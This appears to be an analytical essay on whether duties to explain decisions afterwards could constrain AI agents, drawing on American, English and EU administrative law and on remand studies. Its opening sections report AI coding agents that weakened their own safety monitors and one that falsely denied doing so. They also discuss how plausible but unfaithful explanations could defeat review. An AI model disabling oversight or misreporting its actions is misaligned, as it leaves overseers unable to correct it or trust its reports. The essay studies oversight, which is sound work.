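# After-the-fact explanation requirements for powerful AI agents

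## How a duty to explain afterwards could constrain an agent

A reason-giving requirement obliges whoever makes a decision to state the reasons for it to someone entitled to ask. Public officials have long had such duties, and lawmakers have begun to extend them to decisions that involve software. Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, provides a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems. Under such a requirement, an AI agent can act without asking first but must explain why afterwards.

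In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its coding agents, running on the GPT-6 Astra model, had dropped a safeguard during a routine internal job. According to The News International's *OpenAI admits AI agents weakened internal safety monitors and falsely denied it*, a user then asked the agent directly whether it had done so, and the agent said no. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the agent "falsely claimed" otherwise. The user had asked only for a self-report, a statement of what the agent did. Under a reason-giving requirement, the agent must also explain why it did it, which is harder to answer and much harder to check.

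The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* describes AI agents as programs that carry out tasks without human involvement. A coding agent, for example, is a language model with access to tools. It reads the task, writes some reasoning, edits a file or runs a command, looks at the result, and repeats this until it judges the task done. One instruction can set off hundreds of actions that nobody approved in advance. Requiring explanations afterwards is attractive because it takes less effort than approving each step.

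Explanations take time and effort, and people do not demand them for everything. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, give the example of medicine, where newly graduated doctors explain their decisions to senior colleagues but experienced doctors mostly do not, because explaining would leave less time for patients. They find that society expects an explanation when a decision affected someone else, when it would be useful to know that the decision was wrong, and when there is some reason to suspect an error. Suspicion can arise without a bad outcome. Company directors, for example, may have to explain decisions that look proper, because they have both the means and the temptation to benefit themselves. A powerful agent is probably most like the directors, since its work may look fine to a person who has no time to go through it.

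### What kind of account

Explaining an act means saying what caused it, while justifying it means saying what counts in its favor. Writers define these terms differently. Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, treat explanation as a part of justification and use "reason-giving" for both. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), on the regulation of public-sector AI, separates "descriptive" from "normative" explainability and calls the latter justifiability.

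The October case shows why a reviewer (the court, person or model that judges whether an explanation is acceptable) has to distinguish explanation from justification. OpenAI disclosed it together with a similar incident involving an agent on its GPT-6.1 Sol model. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* quotes the company as saying that both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards, then read routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. That is a limited explanation but not a justification, because whether the instructions gave permission depends on what the people who wrote them meant and on the company's rules. An agent could also produce an excellent justification that played no part in its choice.

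Doshi-Velez and colleagues offer a usable test for the causal part. An explanation should let an observer work out how much a particular input influenced the result, by answering any of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing one of them would have changed the decision, or why two similar cases came out differently. For the coding agent, an observer would want to know whether it would have kept the safeguard under a slightly different instruction, and why other agents on comparable jobs kept theirs. These questions have true answers that don't depend on how well anyone explains what happened.

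A faithful explanation names the factors that produced the action. A plausible explanation is one that a reader finds convincing, whether or not it is faithful. In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) argue that language models are good at giving plausible explanations because they are trained on an enormous range of human writing and then pushed by human feedback towards answers that people find coherent, neither of which has much to do with faithfulness. In one of their examples, a model had to say whether a sentence about the footballer David Silva taking a throw-in was plausible. It first chose option (B), which meant "plausible", and explained that throw-ins are a common part of the game. When the options were swapped, it again chose (B), which now meant "implausible", and explained that midfielders do not typically take throw-ins. Each explanation is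 convincing on its own, but neither mentions the order of the options, which was the only thing that had changed.

It also matters when a decision-maker gives its reasons. It records contemporaneous reasons when it makes the decision, before anyone challenges it, and composes an ex-post explanation after acting. An ex-post explanation may be a post-hoc rationalization, a justification that did not drive the decision, even if its author sincerely believes it. Doshi-Velez and colleagues call humans "notoriously inaccurate" when they supply rationales after the event. In *Record Sufficiency*, a study of what decision records must contain, Brandes (2026) argues that a reader cannot tell an accurate later record from a rationalization. American courts hold agencies to their original grounds partly for that reason.

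Reasons that an agent records when it acts have a modest advantage over reasons it gives later, because the agent knows less about which objection is coming and has less opportunity to fit its reasons to it. The recorded reasons can still be false, even when the agent gives true ones a week later.

### Anticipation and review

A duty to explain its actions afterwards could lead an agent to choose differently because it expects someone to ask about them. The agent's explanation could also help other people detect, correct and punish bad acts.

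Wasserman Rozen and colleagues write that people who must give reasons decide more slowly and carefully, and feel some pressure to choose what they can defend. The mere possibility of being asked can have this effect. But they trace much of this pressure to concerns about reputation, colleagues' approval and unpleasant consequences if the decision is reviewed. A prediction machine has none of these concerns, and they conclude that explanations from such machines largely fail to improve the decisions themselves.

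The argument is strong against a system that computes a score while a separate tool composes the explanation, because the coming explanation cannot affect the score. It is weaker against a language-model agent, which reasons in text before it acts. Telling such an agent that it will have to account for every change adds an input to that reasoning and could in principle alter its choice, though not necessarily for the better. The agent may try to write down its reasons, discover that it has none, and stop. It may also prefer whichever option is easiest to defend, or just prepare a better story. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that the need to explain has both good and bad effects on people's decisions too. Brief reflection is evidently not enough, since the October agents reflected on the safeguards before weakening them.

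Review depends less on the agent's character. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question it and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The explanation is only the first step. Review could still control an agent with no wish to behave well, provided that the questioning, judgment and consequences also work.

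### What review depends on

A duty to explain afterwards can constrain an agent only if the account is true, the reviewer can tell whether it is true, the record is intact, and a bad answer has a consequence that matters to the agent. The record is the evidence of an action that exists apart from the explanation, such as logs, files and messages.

Rules about the form of an explanation cannot guarantee that it is true. Brandes took three synthetic decision records and made 164 variants, each with a single defect. The standard automated check, which compares a record with a fixed template, rejected every variant that lacked a required field and accepted all the others. It also accepted a record whose claim, rule and limits were all empty. Brandes added checks of internal consistency, but a false record could still pass them all, because a record's truth depends on facts outside it. Tests on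 synthetic records cannot show how often real ones are false, but these tests do show that an agent could comply with a detailed format and still mislead its reviewer completely.

A false account does less damage when the reviewer can recognize it, so these two conditions partly substitute for each other. If the agent truthfully describes a forbidden act, the reviewer can condemn the act. If it lies, the reviewer must first catch the lie, and the explanation does little to help with that. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) ranks four grounds on which a person might contest an algorithm's decision. Explanations, even combined with human intuition, support only the two weakest, such as showing that some nearby case is open to challenge. Stronger grounds need other evidence, for instance that different models disagree about the case (predictive multiplicity).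 The paper is about decisions on individuals, not agents working on a codebase, but the problem carries over, because a reviewer who has only the agent's account can assess little beyond its coherence.

A duty to explain sometimes produces hardly any explanation to assess. The EU's Digital Services Act obliges hosting services to give users a clear and specific statement of reasons when they restrict content, including why the content breaks the rule. Brandes examined 25 statements from 25 platforms and found that 18 had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. A stricter reading raised the number to 24. A language model did the coding and Brandes checked it, so the exact counts deserve some caution, but most of the statements left out this required explanation.

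The intact record allows a reviewer to contradict the agent. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) holds that a claim about an agent is checkable only if the policy, the scope, the records and their writers, and the rule for deciding are all fixed before the check, and if the auditor can obtain the records. Agents add three requirements. The records must cover the actions at issue. An authorization must attach to the specific arguments of an action, since permission to send one email does not cover every email. And the log must be complete as well as untampered with, since an authentic log can still omit a relevant entry. Brandes relies on the related result that a record written only by the audited party cannot establish that nothing is missing.

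In the October case, the agent dropped a safeguard that was part of the system for catching misbehavior. The act that called for an explanation therefore also threatened the evidence needed to check that explanation. OpenAI could call the agent's denial false only because it had some evidence besides what the agent said.

A duty to explain could also constrain an agent through the consequences of a bad answer. An official who gives one may lose a case or a career, but it is unclear what a coding agent would lose. Doshi-Velez and colleagues observe that society does not demand explanations that nobody can act on; a casino, for example, has no use for a winning gambler's reasons. Ghaffary (2026), in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*, reported that OpenAI promised additional reviews and stricter safety requirements after the October incidents. These are sensible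 corrections, and correction is part of the purpose of review, but it is not obvious that they penalize the agent.

### A simple model of deterrence

A little arithmetic shows how the conditions interact. The model is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate of how any real system behaves. Suppose that an agent stands to gain G from a forbidden act. Afterwards it must explain itself. Let q be the chance that the reviewer rejects the explanation, and S the cost of rejection to the agent. The expected cost of the act is then q × S, and the duty deters the act only if

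q × S > G.

If G = 10 and S = 50, deterrence needs q to exceed 10/50, or 0.2. A reviewer who rejects such explanations three times in ten imposes an expected penalty of 0.3 × 50 = 15, which is more than the agent gains from the act. But if the agent learns to write a better explanation of the same act and q falls to 0.1, the expected penalty drops to 5 and the agent comes out 5 ahead, even though the act is just as harmful. S would have to rise above 100 to restore deterrence through the penalty alone.

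If the agent is indifferent to rejection, S is zero, so q × S is zero even when the reviewer rejects every explanation. A small S also fails to deter the agent. If S is 8 and rejection is certain, the agent loses 8 but gains 10.

Two refinements make the requirement harder to meet. First, q includes the chance that anyone asks for an explanation at all. If the reviewer questions half of the agent's acts and rejects three in ten of the bad explanations she hears, q is 0.15, which is below the threshold. Second, she has to reject selectively. If she rejects honest explanations of permitted acts as often as dishonest ones, she deters useful work as well as harmful work.

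The worry about powerful agents is mostly about q. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) compares a deceptive model to a stock trader who breaks the law to earn more and hides the evidence. To an outside observer, a trader who does this well looks as lawful as an honest one, and more effective. The skills that make an agent useful, such as writing clearly and judging what the reader wants, would tend to lower q unless the reviewer's evidence improves at least as fast.

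The model assumes an agent that weighs gains against costs, and the October agent may not have done so. OpenAI has not settled whether its models tend to avoid monitoring or were just overzealous in following instructions. If they were just overzealous, there may have been no gain G to outweigh, and a larger penalty would not have changed the agent's choice. Review could still have helped people find and repair the mistake, though the agent's false answer made that harder.

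## What administrative law demands of officials

Administrative law governs how public agencies use the powers that legislatures give them. For more than eighty years, American courts have been developing a requirement that federal agencies give reasons for their decisions. When a court finds an official's explanation inadequate, it returns the decision to the agency or cancels it, but rarely punishes the official. The agency is then prevented, at least temporarily, from doing what it wanted to do.

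### How a challenge proceeds

Most challenges to agency decisions rest on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. Someone harmed by a decision sues the agency, and the court first decides whether it may review the decision. It usually may, but the Act exempts matters that another statute shields from review or that the law leaves to the agency's discretion. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) confines the discretion exemption to rare statutes so broad that a court has "no law to apply". Under the Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of Univ. of Cal.* (2020), however, an agency's refusal to start enforcement proceedings normally falls within the exemption, so an official who declines to prosecute a company usually owes a court no explanation.

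If a court can review a decision, it looks for the agency's reasons. Congress requires formal findings for certain rules and for certain decisions that follow a hearing. In other cases the reasons may be in a memorandum or a letter, or the agency may have published none.

The court checks the agency's reasons against the administrative record, the material the agency had before it when it decided. The agency assembles this record itself. Courts presume that officials have acted properly, so a challenger who believes something is missing has to give the court grounds for thinking so.

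The arbitrary-and-capricious test takes its name from the words of the Act. The court asks whether the agency considered the relevant factors and whether it made a clear error of judgment. In *Overton Park*, the justices called for a careful inquiry into the facts but forbade judges to replace the agency's judgment with their own, so a judge may have to uphold a decision he or she thinks unwise.

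If the agency fails the test, the court usually orders a remand, which returns the decision to the agency for new reasons or a new decision. It may also order vacatur, which cancels the decision's legal effect. Judges sometimes leave a decision in force during the remand, typically when the agency can probably fix its explanation and canceling the decision would be disruptive.

### The *Chenery* cases

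The dispute that produced the rule against substitute reasons reached the Supreme Court twice. Federal Water Service Corporation was a holding company with water, gas and electricity subsidiaries in thirteen states. Its managers, including C. T. Chenery, controlled it through one class of common stock. In November 1937 the company registered under a new statute on utility holding companies and asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to approve a reorganization. The managers withdrew three plans after the Commission objected to giving holders of the controlling stock a stake in the new company. Their fourth plan, of March 1940, canceled that stock and gave nearly all of the new company to the preferred stockholders.

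According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *SEC v. Chenery Corp* (1943), the managers bought 12,407 of the 159,269 preferred shares through brokers while the plans were pending, including 8,618 for Chenery himself. They paid $328,346.89, or about $26 a share. Under the fourth plan, the 12,407 shares would have become stock with a book value of $1,162,431.90, or about $94 for each old share. The managers would have held more than a tenth of the new company's common stock. They admitted buying the shares to protect their interests in the company.

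The Commission found no fraud or concealment and accepted that the managers had paid a fair price, but it still refused to let their shares convert like everyone else's. It reasoned that managers owe stockholders a duty of fair dealing during a reorganization, and that courts had long restricted trustees who trade in property they hold for others. It said it was only applying these court-made principles. Its September 1941 order approved the plan on condition that the managers surrender the shares at cost plus 4 percent interest.

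The justices voted four to three not to uphold the order. Justice Felix Frankfurter found that the cases the Commission had cited concerned other situations, such as fraud or the duties of formal trustees. The Commission now conceded that courts did not forbid directors to buy their company's stock merely because they were directors.

The Commission's lawyers had a better argument. They said the Commission knew from long experience that managers who start and steer a reorganization hold a strategic position that makes any trading by them suspect. Frankfurter agreed that Congress had given the Commission power to act on such a judgment, but found that the Commission had not made one. He wrote that courts had to measure its action by what it did, "not by what it might have done".

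Appeal courts treat lower courts more generously than agencies. If a trial judge reached the right result for a wrong reason, the appeal court affirms, since sending the case back would waste time. Frankfurter compared the Commission with a jury instead. Appeal judges cannot find a fact that only a jury may find, and they likewise cannot make a policy judgment that Congress assigned to an agency, even to help the agency win. He added that courts cannot review a decision without knowing the considerations behind it. The first argument protects Congress's choice of who decides and the second protects the court's ability to do its own job, so neither is about catching dishonest officials.

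Justice Hugo Black, dissenting, thought the Commission's grounds were already clear. The Commission had found that the plan would harm investors if the managers kept this profit, and he could not imagine how "more words or different words" would make its purpose clearer. He noted that the Commission could now comply by changing the form of its decision.

After the remand, the reorganized company asked the Commission to treat the managers' shares like the others. In February 1945 the Commission refused, relying this time on the statute and its own experience. Managers in a reorganization set accounting and dividend policy, draft the plan, can amend it at any time and may learn early what the Commission thinks. If they are also buying stock, they have a reason to use these powers to keep its price low. The Commission did not accuse these managers of doing so, but it argued that proving that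 managers had not acted unfairly would be practically impossible, so their good faith should make no difference.

In 1947 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the new order. Justice Frank Murphy, who had joined Black's dissent four years earlier, wrote that the Commission had "recast its rationale, and reached the same result". He found this acceptable because the 1943 ruling had decided only that the original reasons could not support the original order. Justice Robert Jackson, who had been in the 1943 majority with Frankfurter, now dissented with him. Jackson wrote that the order, the evidence and the law had not changed. He mocked his colleagues for deferring to the Commission's accumulated experience with a problem it had never faced, and warned that judicial review would become "a hopeless formality" for those who sue.

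Jackson was right that the managers gained little from their victory in 1943, but it helped later companies. The 1941 order rested on a misreading of old cases, whereas the 1945 order committed the Commission to a claim about how managers can manipulate a reorganization. Those companies could read that claim, dispute it and quote it back to the Commission.

The two rulings also show that an agency can, oddly, make a late reason legally contemporaneous by deciding again. The reasons the Court accepted in 1947 as the basis for a new decision closely resemble those the Commission's lawyers had offered in 1943, which the Court had refused as support for the old one. The Court did not ask either time whether those reasons had really moved the Commission.

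### What later cases added

The late explanation in *Overton Park* came in affidavits, whereas *Chenery* dealt with arguments that lawyers made in court. Federal law barred the Secretary of Transportation from funding a highway through a public park if a "feasible and prudent" alternative existed. In 1968 and 1969 he approved a six-lane interstate through a 342-acre park in Memphis, which would take 26 acres of the park, without stating why other routes were unsuitable. When residents and conservation groups sued, the government submitted affidavits prepared for the lawsuit, and two lower courts relied on them.

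The U.S. Supreme Court called the affidavits post-hoc rationalizations and ordered a review based on the full record that the Secretary had before him when he decided. It did not require formal findings. If the record was too bare, the trial court could question the officials involved or accept new findings from the Secretary, but it had to view those findings critically. American law therefore admits some after-the-fact explanations, as a second-best source for judges to read alongside documents that predate the lawsuit.

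*Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) concerns the content of officials' reasons. In 1977 the Department of Transportation required new cars to have either airbags or automatic seatbelts, and expected about 60 percent to have airbags. By 1981 manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99 percent of cars, and most of these belts would detach easily. The department's traffic safety agency concluded that it could no longer count on much benefit from the rule, which would cost about $1 billion, and rescinded it.

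The Court found two gaps between the evidence and this choice. If the problem was that people could detach the belts, the agency could have required airbags, which it still considered effective, but it never discussed that option. It had also dismissed automatic belts too quickly. Drivers of Volkswagen Rabbits used manual belts 34 percent of the time and automatic belts 84 percent of the time. The agency replied that the automatic belts in those cars had an ignition lock that discouraged people from detaching them, and the justices left it to the agency to judge how much the figures proved. But the agency had not considered that many people fail to buckle up because they forget, and that an automatic belt protects a forgetful driver unless someone has detached it.

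The opinion also lists the usual ways an agency can fail the arbitrary-and-capricious test. It may rely on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, or overlook an important aspect of the problem. Its explanation may run counter to the evidence, or be too implausible to attribute to expertise or a difference of view. The Court looks for a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". A judge can check for that connection by comparing the explanation with the record, without knowing anything about the official's state of mind. The agency did change course in this case, and its next rule phased in automatic restraints, as judges Starr and Mikva noted in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company* when that rule reached a court.

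*Regents* concerned what an agency may add to its reasons after a court has found them inadequate. Under Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA), about 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children and lacked legal status could stay and work for renewable two-year periods. In September 2017 the acting Secretary of Homeland Security, Elaine Duke, ended the program, saying it was illegal. A federal court found her explanation inadequate and gave the department 90 days to issue a fuller one. Her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, left Duke's decision in place and wrote a memorandum defending it. She repeated that the program was illegal, added that its legality was at least doubtful, and gave several policy reasons, such as a preference for case-by-case decisions.

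According to the U.S. Supreme Court, an agency in this position can either explain its original reasons more fully, without adding new ones, or make a new decision for any lawful reason, following the procedures for new decisions. Nielsen had chosen to explain, so the justices disregarded any reasons in her memorandum that Duke had not relied on. They found Duke's own reasoning inadequate because she had not considered continuing to defer deportations while ending the associated benefits, or how far people had come to rely on the program. Nobody in the case disputed that the department could end DACA if it did so properly.

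Justice Brett Kavanaugh objected that the rule restricts what lawyers may argue, not what agencies may do, and that demanding a new decision was a useless formality. His objection has some force because Nielsen had the authority to decide and was writing at a court's invitation. Chief Justice John Roberts answered that "the problem is the timing, not the speaker". By the time Nielsen wrote her memorandum, three courts had identified flaws in Duke's explanation, and an official who knows the flaws can write a new explanation to avoid them as easily as a lawyer can. Roberts added that people need to know an agency's grounds in time to respond to them, and that late reasons force courts and litigants to deal with a justification that keeps changing.

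In *Calcutt v. FDIC* (2023), the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a bank regulator, had barred Harry Calcutt, the former head of a Michigan bank, from the industry. An appeals court found that the regulator had applied the wrong legal test for whether his conduct caused certain harms, but upheld the ban because it thought the evidence was sufficient anyway. The Supreme Court reversed in an unsigned opinion. It held that the regulator had to reconsider the case under the correct test, and that a court could skip that step only if the law left the agency no choice about the result.

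### The limit on sincerity

An official can satisfy all of these rules with reasons that he does not believe, and courts have mostly chosen not to examine whether he believes them. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), a dispute over fees at the Kansas City stockyards, lawyers had questioned the Secretary of Agriculture at trial about how closely he studied the record and whom he consulted. Frankfurter, writing for the Court, said that the Secretary should never have been questioned about this. Nobody may cross-examine a judge about how he reached a decision, and Frankfurter thought that officials deserved the same respect.

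One of Frankfurter's own letters suggests what such questioning could turn up. Nine days before the first *Chenery* ruling, Frankfurter (1943) wrote to the Chief Justice that a general SEC rule on managers' trading would have created "a totally different situation". He preferred to indicate this "by innuendo rather than explicitly", so that the Commission would not take it as a hint to issue such a rule. His published opinion, which requires agencies to disclose their grounds clearly, raises the possibility of a general rule but does not disclose this concern.

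Officials may also omit a motive that everybody can guess. In *State Farm*, the agency's published explanation for its change of view was about seatbelts. Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting in part, observed that the change seemed to be related to the election of a president from a different party. He considered that a perfectly reasonable basis for reappraising a rule.

Where an agency made findings at the time of its decision, *Overton Park* lets challengers question officials about their thinking only after "a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior". Challengers rarely meet that standard and go on to win, but they did in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had decided to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. He said the Justice Department had requested the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which prohibits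 racial discrimination in voting. In a later memorandum, he disclosed that he had been considering the question before the Justice Department made its request, and that he had asked the department whether it would make one.

The challengers argued that the administrative record must be incomplete. The trial court agreed, and the parties added more than 12,000 pages to it. The added emails showed that Ross and his staff had begun exploring the question soon after he took office, had tried to get other agencies to request it, and had eventually persuaded the Justice Department to do so. The trial court also ordered officials to testify, although the Supreme Court put Ross's deposition on hold.

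The justices held that Ross could reasonably add a citizenship question to the census to get more complete data. The Census Bureau would have to estimate the citizenship of 13.8 million people with the question and about 35 million without it. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) describes the rationale as reasonable and reasonably explained, but contrived. LexisNexis' *Ross' Rationale for Census Citizenship Question 'Contrived'* (2019) reproduces the passage in which Roberts wrote that the evidence did not match the explanation Ross gave. The Texas Tribune's *U.S. Supreme Court puts census citizenship question on hold* (2019) quotes him as saying that review must be more than "an empty ritual".

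The ruling applies to few cases. Roberts contrasted this case, in which the only stated reason seemed to be invented, with the typical one, in which an agency has both stated and unstated reasons. According to Ballotpedia's *Department of Commerce v. New York*, the dissenters still feared that the ruling would open a new way to challenge agency decisions solely for pretext. That fear is understandable, because mixed motives are normal in government and searching for them is slow and intrusive. The search succeeded here largely because the officials had left emails and a court ordered the government to produce them. Officials who had arranged the pretext by telephone would have been much less likely to be caught.

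Even then, the Court rejected only the department's explanation. As SCOTUSblog reported, the department could try again, but it had told the justices that it needed to finalize the census form within days. The administration gave up on the question that July, and the Congressional Research Service (2019) thought this would probably end the remaining lawsuits. The printing schedule probably did as much as the ruling to keep the question off the form.

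### England and the European Union

English common law, by contrast, places no general duty on officials to give reasons, but judges imply one where fairness requires it. The leading case is *R v Home Secretary, ex parte Doody* (1993), brought by four prisoners serving mandatory life sentences for murder. The Home Secretary set the minimum period each had to serve after taking advice from the judges, but did not tell the prisoners what the judges had recommended or why he had departed from it. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that he had to tell them both. Lord Mustill repeated that there was no general duty to give reasons, then gave two grounds for an exception. Fairness required that a prisoner know how the minister had reached such an important decision about him, and without reasons the prisoner could not tell whether it contained an error that a court could correct.

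European Union law imposes a general duty to give reasons on the Union's own institutions. Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires legal acts to state the reasons on which they are based. Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights, on good administration, obliges the administration to give reasons for its decisions. A person challenging a Commission decision does not first have to persuade a court that fairness requires reasons in her case, as an English prisoner did. The European Court of Justice also has a rule against late reasons. In *Michel v Parliament* (1981), it held that an institution must in principle give its reasons together with the decision, and cannot remedy a failure to do so by explaining itself once the case is in court.

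American law lies between the two. Many statutes require findings, but the Supreme Court reviewed the Secretary's decision in *Overton Park* even though no statute required him to make any. An agency that expects a lawsuit has a strong incentive to write down its reasons, because its lawyers will not be able to supply them later.

### A ground that the agency has to live with

Where the duty applies, each of these systems gives the challenger a ground for the decision that stays fixed while the case proceeds. The ground is public, so others can rely on it or attack it, and a court can compare it with the law and the record. It also limits what the agency can do later. Under *State Farm*, an agency that changes course must give a reasoned analysis for the change, which is harder if its earlier reasons are on file and still look correct.

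The duty to give reasons does not ensure that officials reveal their true motives. An official who wants something for a private or political reason will usually succeed if he can also find a lawful reason that the evidence supports. The duty still restricts insincere officials, because they cannot make decisions for which no such reason exists. It also does not guarantee a different outcome, as the managers of Federal Water learned. How often agencies reach the same result after a remand is an empirical question.

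## What the duty changes in human decisions

Defenders of the duty to give reasons expect it to do more than help courts. They think that officials decide differently when they must explain themselves, and that people subject to official power are owed an explanation regardless. Legal theorists have developed both arguments in detail, but there is much less evidence about what officials actually do. Stiglitz, in *Bureaucratic Reasoning*, calls official reason-giving "surprisingly unexamined empirically".

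### How a reason binds its author

Frederick Schauer's *Giving Reasons* (1995) starts from the observation that a reason is more general than the decision it supports. An official who says she refused an application because of a certain feature implies that the feature counts against any application that has it. She thereby commits herself to deciding later cases the same way, including cases she did not foresee and would prefer to decide differently. She can depart from this commitment only if she has a good argument for doing so.

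Suppose a town official handles applications to sell alcohol after midnight. In March she refuses a bar and writes that it stands within 200 meters of a school. In May a friend of hers applies for a café 150 meters from the same school. If she had written only "refused" in March, she could approve the café and nobody could point to a conflict. Because her reason is on file, she must refuse her friend, explain why the café is different, or abandon the March reason, which would give the bar's owner good grounds to apply again.

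The March reason binds her even if it was a pretext. She may dislike the bar's owner and have noticed the school on a map only afterwards, but the school still counts against her friend's café. Schauer's mechanism can therefore restrain an official whose motives nobody discovers, which is useful in a legal system where judges mostly decline to investigate motives.

She can avoid committing herself by saying that the café serves food, by wording her reasons so narrowly that they never apply again, or by listing four reasons without saying which of them would have been enough. Even a clear commitment has little practical effect unless someone in May remembers what she wrote in March and can complain. Schauer accepts that giving no reasons is sometimes better, because a person who cannot foresee later cases may be wise not to commit herself to a rule for them. Juries, for example, normally give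 no reasons.

Voters do not elect most of the officials who run agencies, so those officials need another source of legitimacy. Jerry Mashaw (2001) argues in *Small Things like Reasons are Put in a Jar* that giving reasons can provide it, because law has authority only if people have reasons to accept its authority. In a comparison of American and European law, Mashaw argues that officials who coerce people without giving reasons treat them as objects of power rather than as citizens who can think for themselves. People who receive reasons can dispute them, organize against them or vote accordingly, even if the decision stands.

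Pretexts weaken Mashaw's argument more than Schauer's. The bar owner who receives the false reason about the school may spend months measuring distances and collecting letters from parents, none of which bears on the real reason he lost. He would arguably have been better off with no reason, since he would at least have known that he had not been told the real one.

### What agencies do after a remand

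Schuck and Elliott (1990), in *To the Chevron Station*, tested whether a ruling against an agency changes what the agency then does, as lawyers who argue about judicial review tend to assume. As part of a large study of federal appeals cases, they traced what happened after courts sent decisions back to agencies in the mid-1980s. Challengers obtained major changes in about 40 percent of the remanded cases. Remands therefore often mattered, but most challengers who won one did not get a substantially different decision. The figure covers remands of many kinds, so it does not isolate the effect of demanding better reasons.

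Ridgway and Ames (2018), in *Misunderstanding Chenery and the Problem of Reasons-or-Bases Review*, come closer to doing so. They examined the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims, which reviews refusals of benefits by the Board of Veterans' Appeals. A statute requires the Board to give "reasons or bases" for its findings, and in about four-fifths of its remands the court faults the Board for giving inadequate ones. In one dataset of 225 issues that the court sent back in early 2011, veterans eventually won on 92, or 41 percent, which is similar to Schuck and Elliott's result. But 60 of those wins depended on evidence added to the file after the remand. Veterans won on only 32 issues, or 14 percent of the total, using the evidence that the Board already had when it first refused.

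For most of the successful veterans, then, the main benefit of the remand was time to find more evidence. That time was valuable, but a court could provide it with less work than it takes to criticize the Board's written explanations. Even the 14 percent may overstate how many errors the court caught, since Ridgway and Ames concede that some of these were close cases in which the remand only led the Board to choose the other permissible answer.

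The court does not seem to have changed the Board's general habits much either. The Board granted benefits on 12 to 15 percent of issues every year from 2005 to 2016. This steady rate is weak evidence by itself, because an improving Board might correct wrongful grants as well as wrongful refusals. The court's inconsistency is stronger evidence. In the 2016 fiscal year, one judge remanded 26 percent of the issues in their cases and another remanded 60 percent. Nearly half of the grounds for remand that year were that the Board had discussed something, but not thoroughly enough for the court. Board members could learn little from such rulings about what makes an explanation adequate, though they might have concluded that it should be longer.

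The results in immigration cases are more encouraging. For *Remand and Dialogue in Administrative Law*, Walker and Saywell (2021) used freedom-of-information requests to learn how immigration judges and the Board of Immigration Appeals decided cases that federal courts had sent back to them. In 213 such cases, the immigrant won at least some of the relief sought in 108, or 51 percent, and lost in 44, or 21 percent, including nine in which the immigrant had failed to appear. The other 61 cases are hard to classify. Officials closed or terminated 34 of them, sometimes because the immigrant had found another way to stay and in at least four cases because the immigrant had died.

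Walker and Saywell conclude that critics exaggerate the risk of an agency finding another reason to refuse. Their numbers support that conclusion for these cases, but the study has no comparison group. Courts presumably send back stronger cases than the ones they reject, and 92 percent of the immigrants had lawyers on remand, so many might have done well before any attentive decision-maker. The wait was also long, averaging 2.2 years and exceeding 1.6 years in half the cases.

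An environmental dispute in Hope Valley, California, shows how much depends on what the agency chooses to do with a remand. Cross-country skiers objected to a 1998 Forest Service map that left a popular road open to snowmobiles. In 2004 a court faulted the agency only for relying on unscientific surveys of conflict between the two groups, a point the skiers had barely raised. The agency could have run better surveys and kept its map. Instead it hired a consultant, worked with local government and reconsidered winter recreation across a larger area. Its 2007 plan sharply restricted snowmobiles around the road, as the skiers had wanted. In *Rethinking the Administrative Remand Rule*, Sanders (2026), who had represented the Forest Service on appeal, says he thinks the agency would almost certainly have reached its old decision again if it had looked only at the surveys.

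In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency should have considered costs before deciding to regulate hazardous emissions from power plants. According to Glicksman and Hammond (2017), in *Agency Behavior and Discretion on Remand*, the agency reissued the rule within months, using cost data it had already collected. They suspect that an agency has almost as much freedom after a remand as before its first decision, unless the court gives it specific orders. The agency did at least respond officially to the cost data, which in Schauer's terms put it on record about how costs bear on such a rule.

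Remand studies miss whatever the duty achieves before anyone sues. If an official drops a bad plan because she cannot defend it in writing, there is no case to count. The studies also capture little of the effect on other decisions, although Walker and Saywell offer some evidence of one. Federal courts review fewer than 2 percent of immigration decisions. But interviews with senior officials in the appeals bodies of twelve agencies indicated that adjudicators at most of them follow remands closely, and that agencies respond with guidance and training as well as new decisions. Officials may flatter their own agencies in interviews. Jordan, in *Ossification Revisited*, examines a possible harm of review: officials who fear the courts may stop making rules or take far too long over them. Jordan finds this effect less severe than critics claim, but accepts that review may discourage agencies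 from making complex rules.

### Expecting to justify a decision

Psychologists can observe what remand studies miss by telling only some people in advance that they will have to justify a judgment. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews this research and finds that accountability sometimes reduces bias, sometimes has no effect and sometimes makes bias worse. It is most likely to produce careful, self-critical thinking when people learn of it before they form an opinion and do not know what their audience believes. It also helps if the audience wants accuracy, cares how they reached the judgment, is reasonably well informed and has a legitimate reason to ask.

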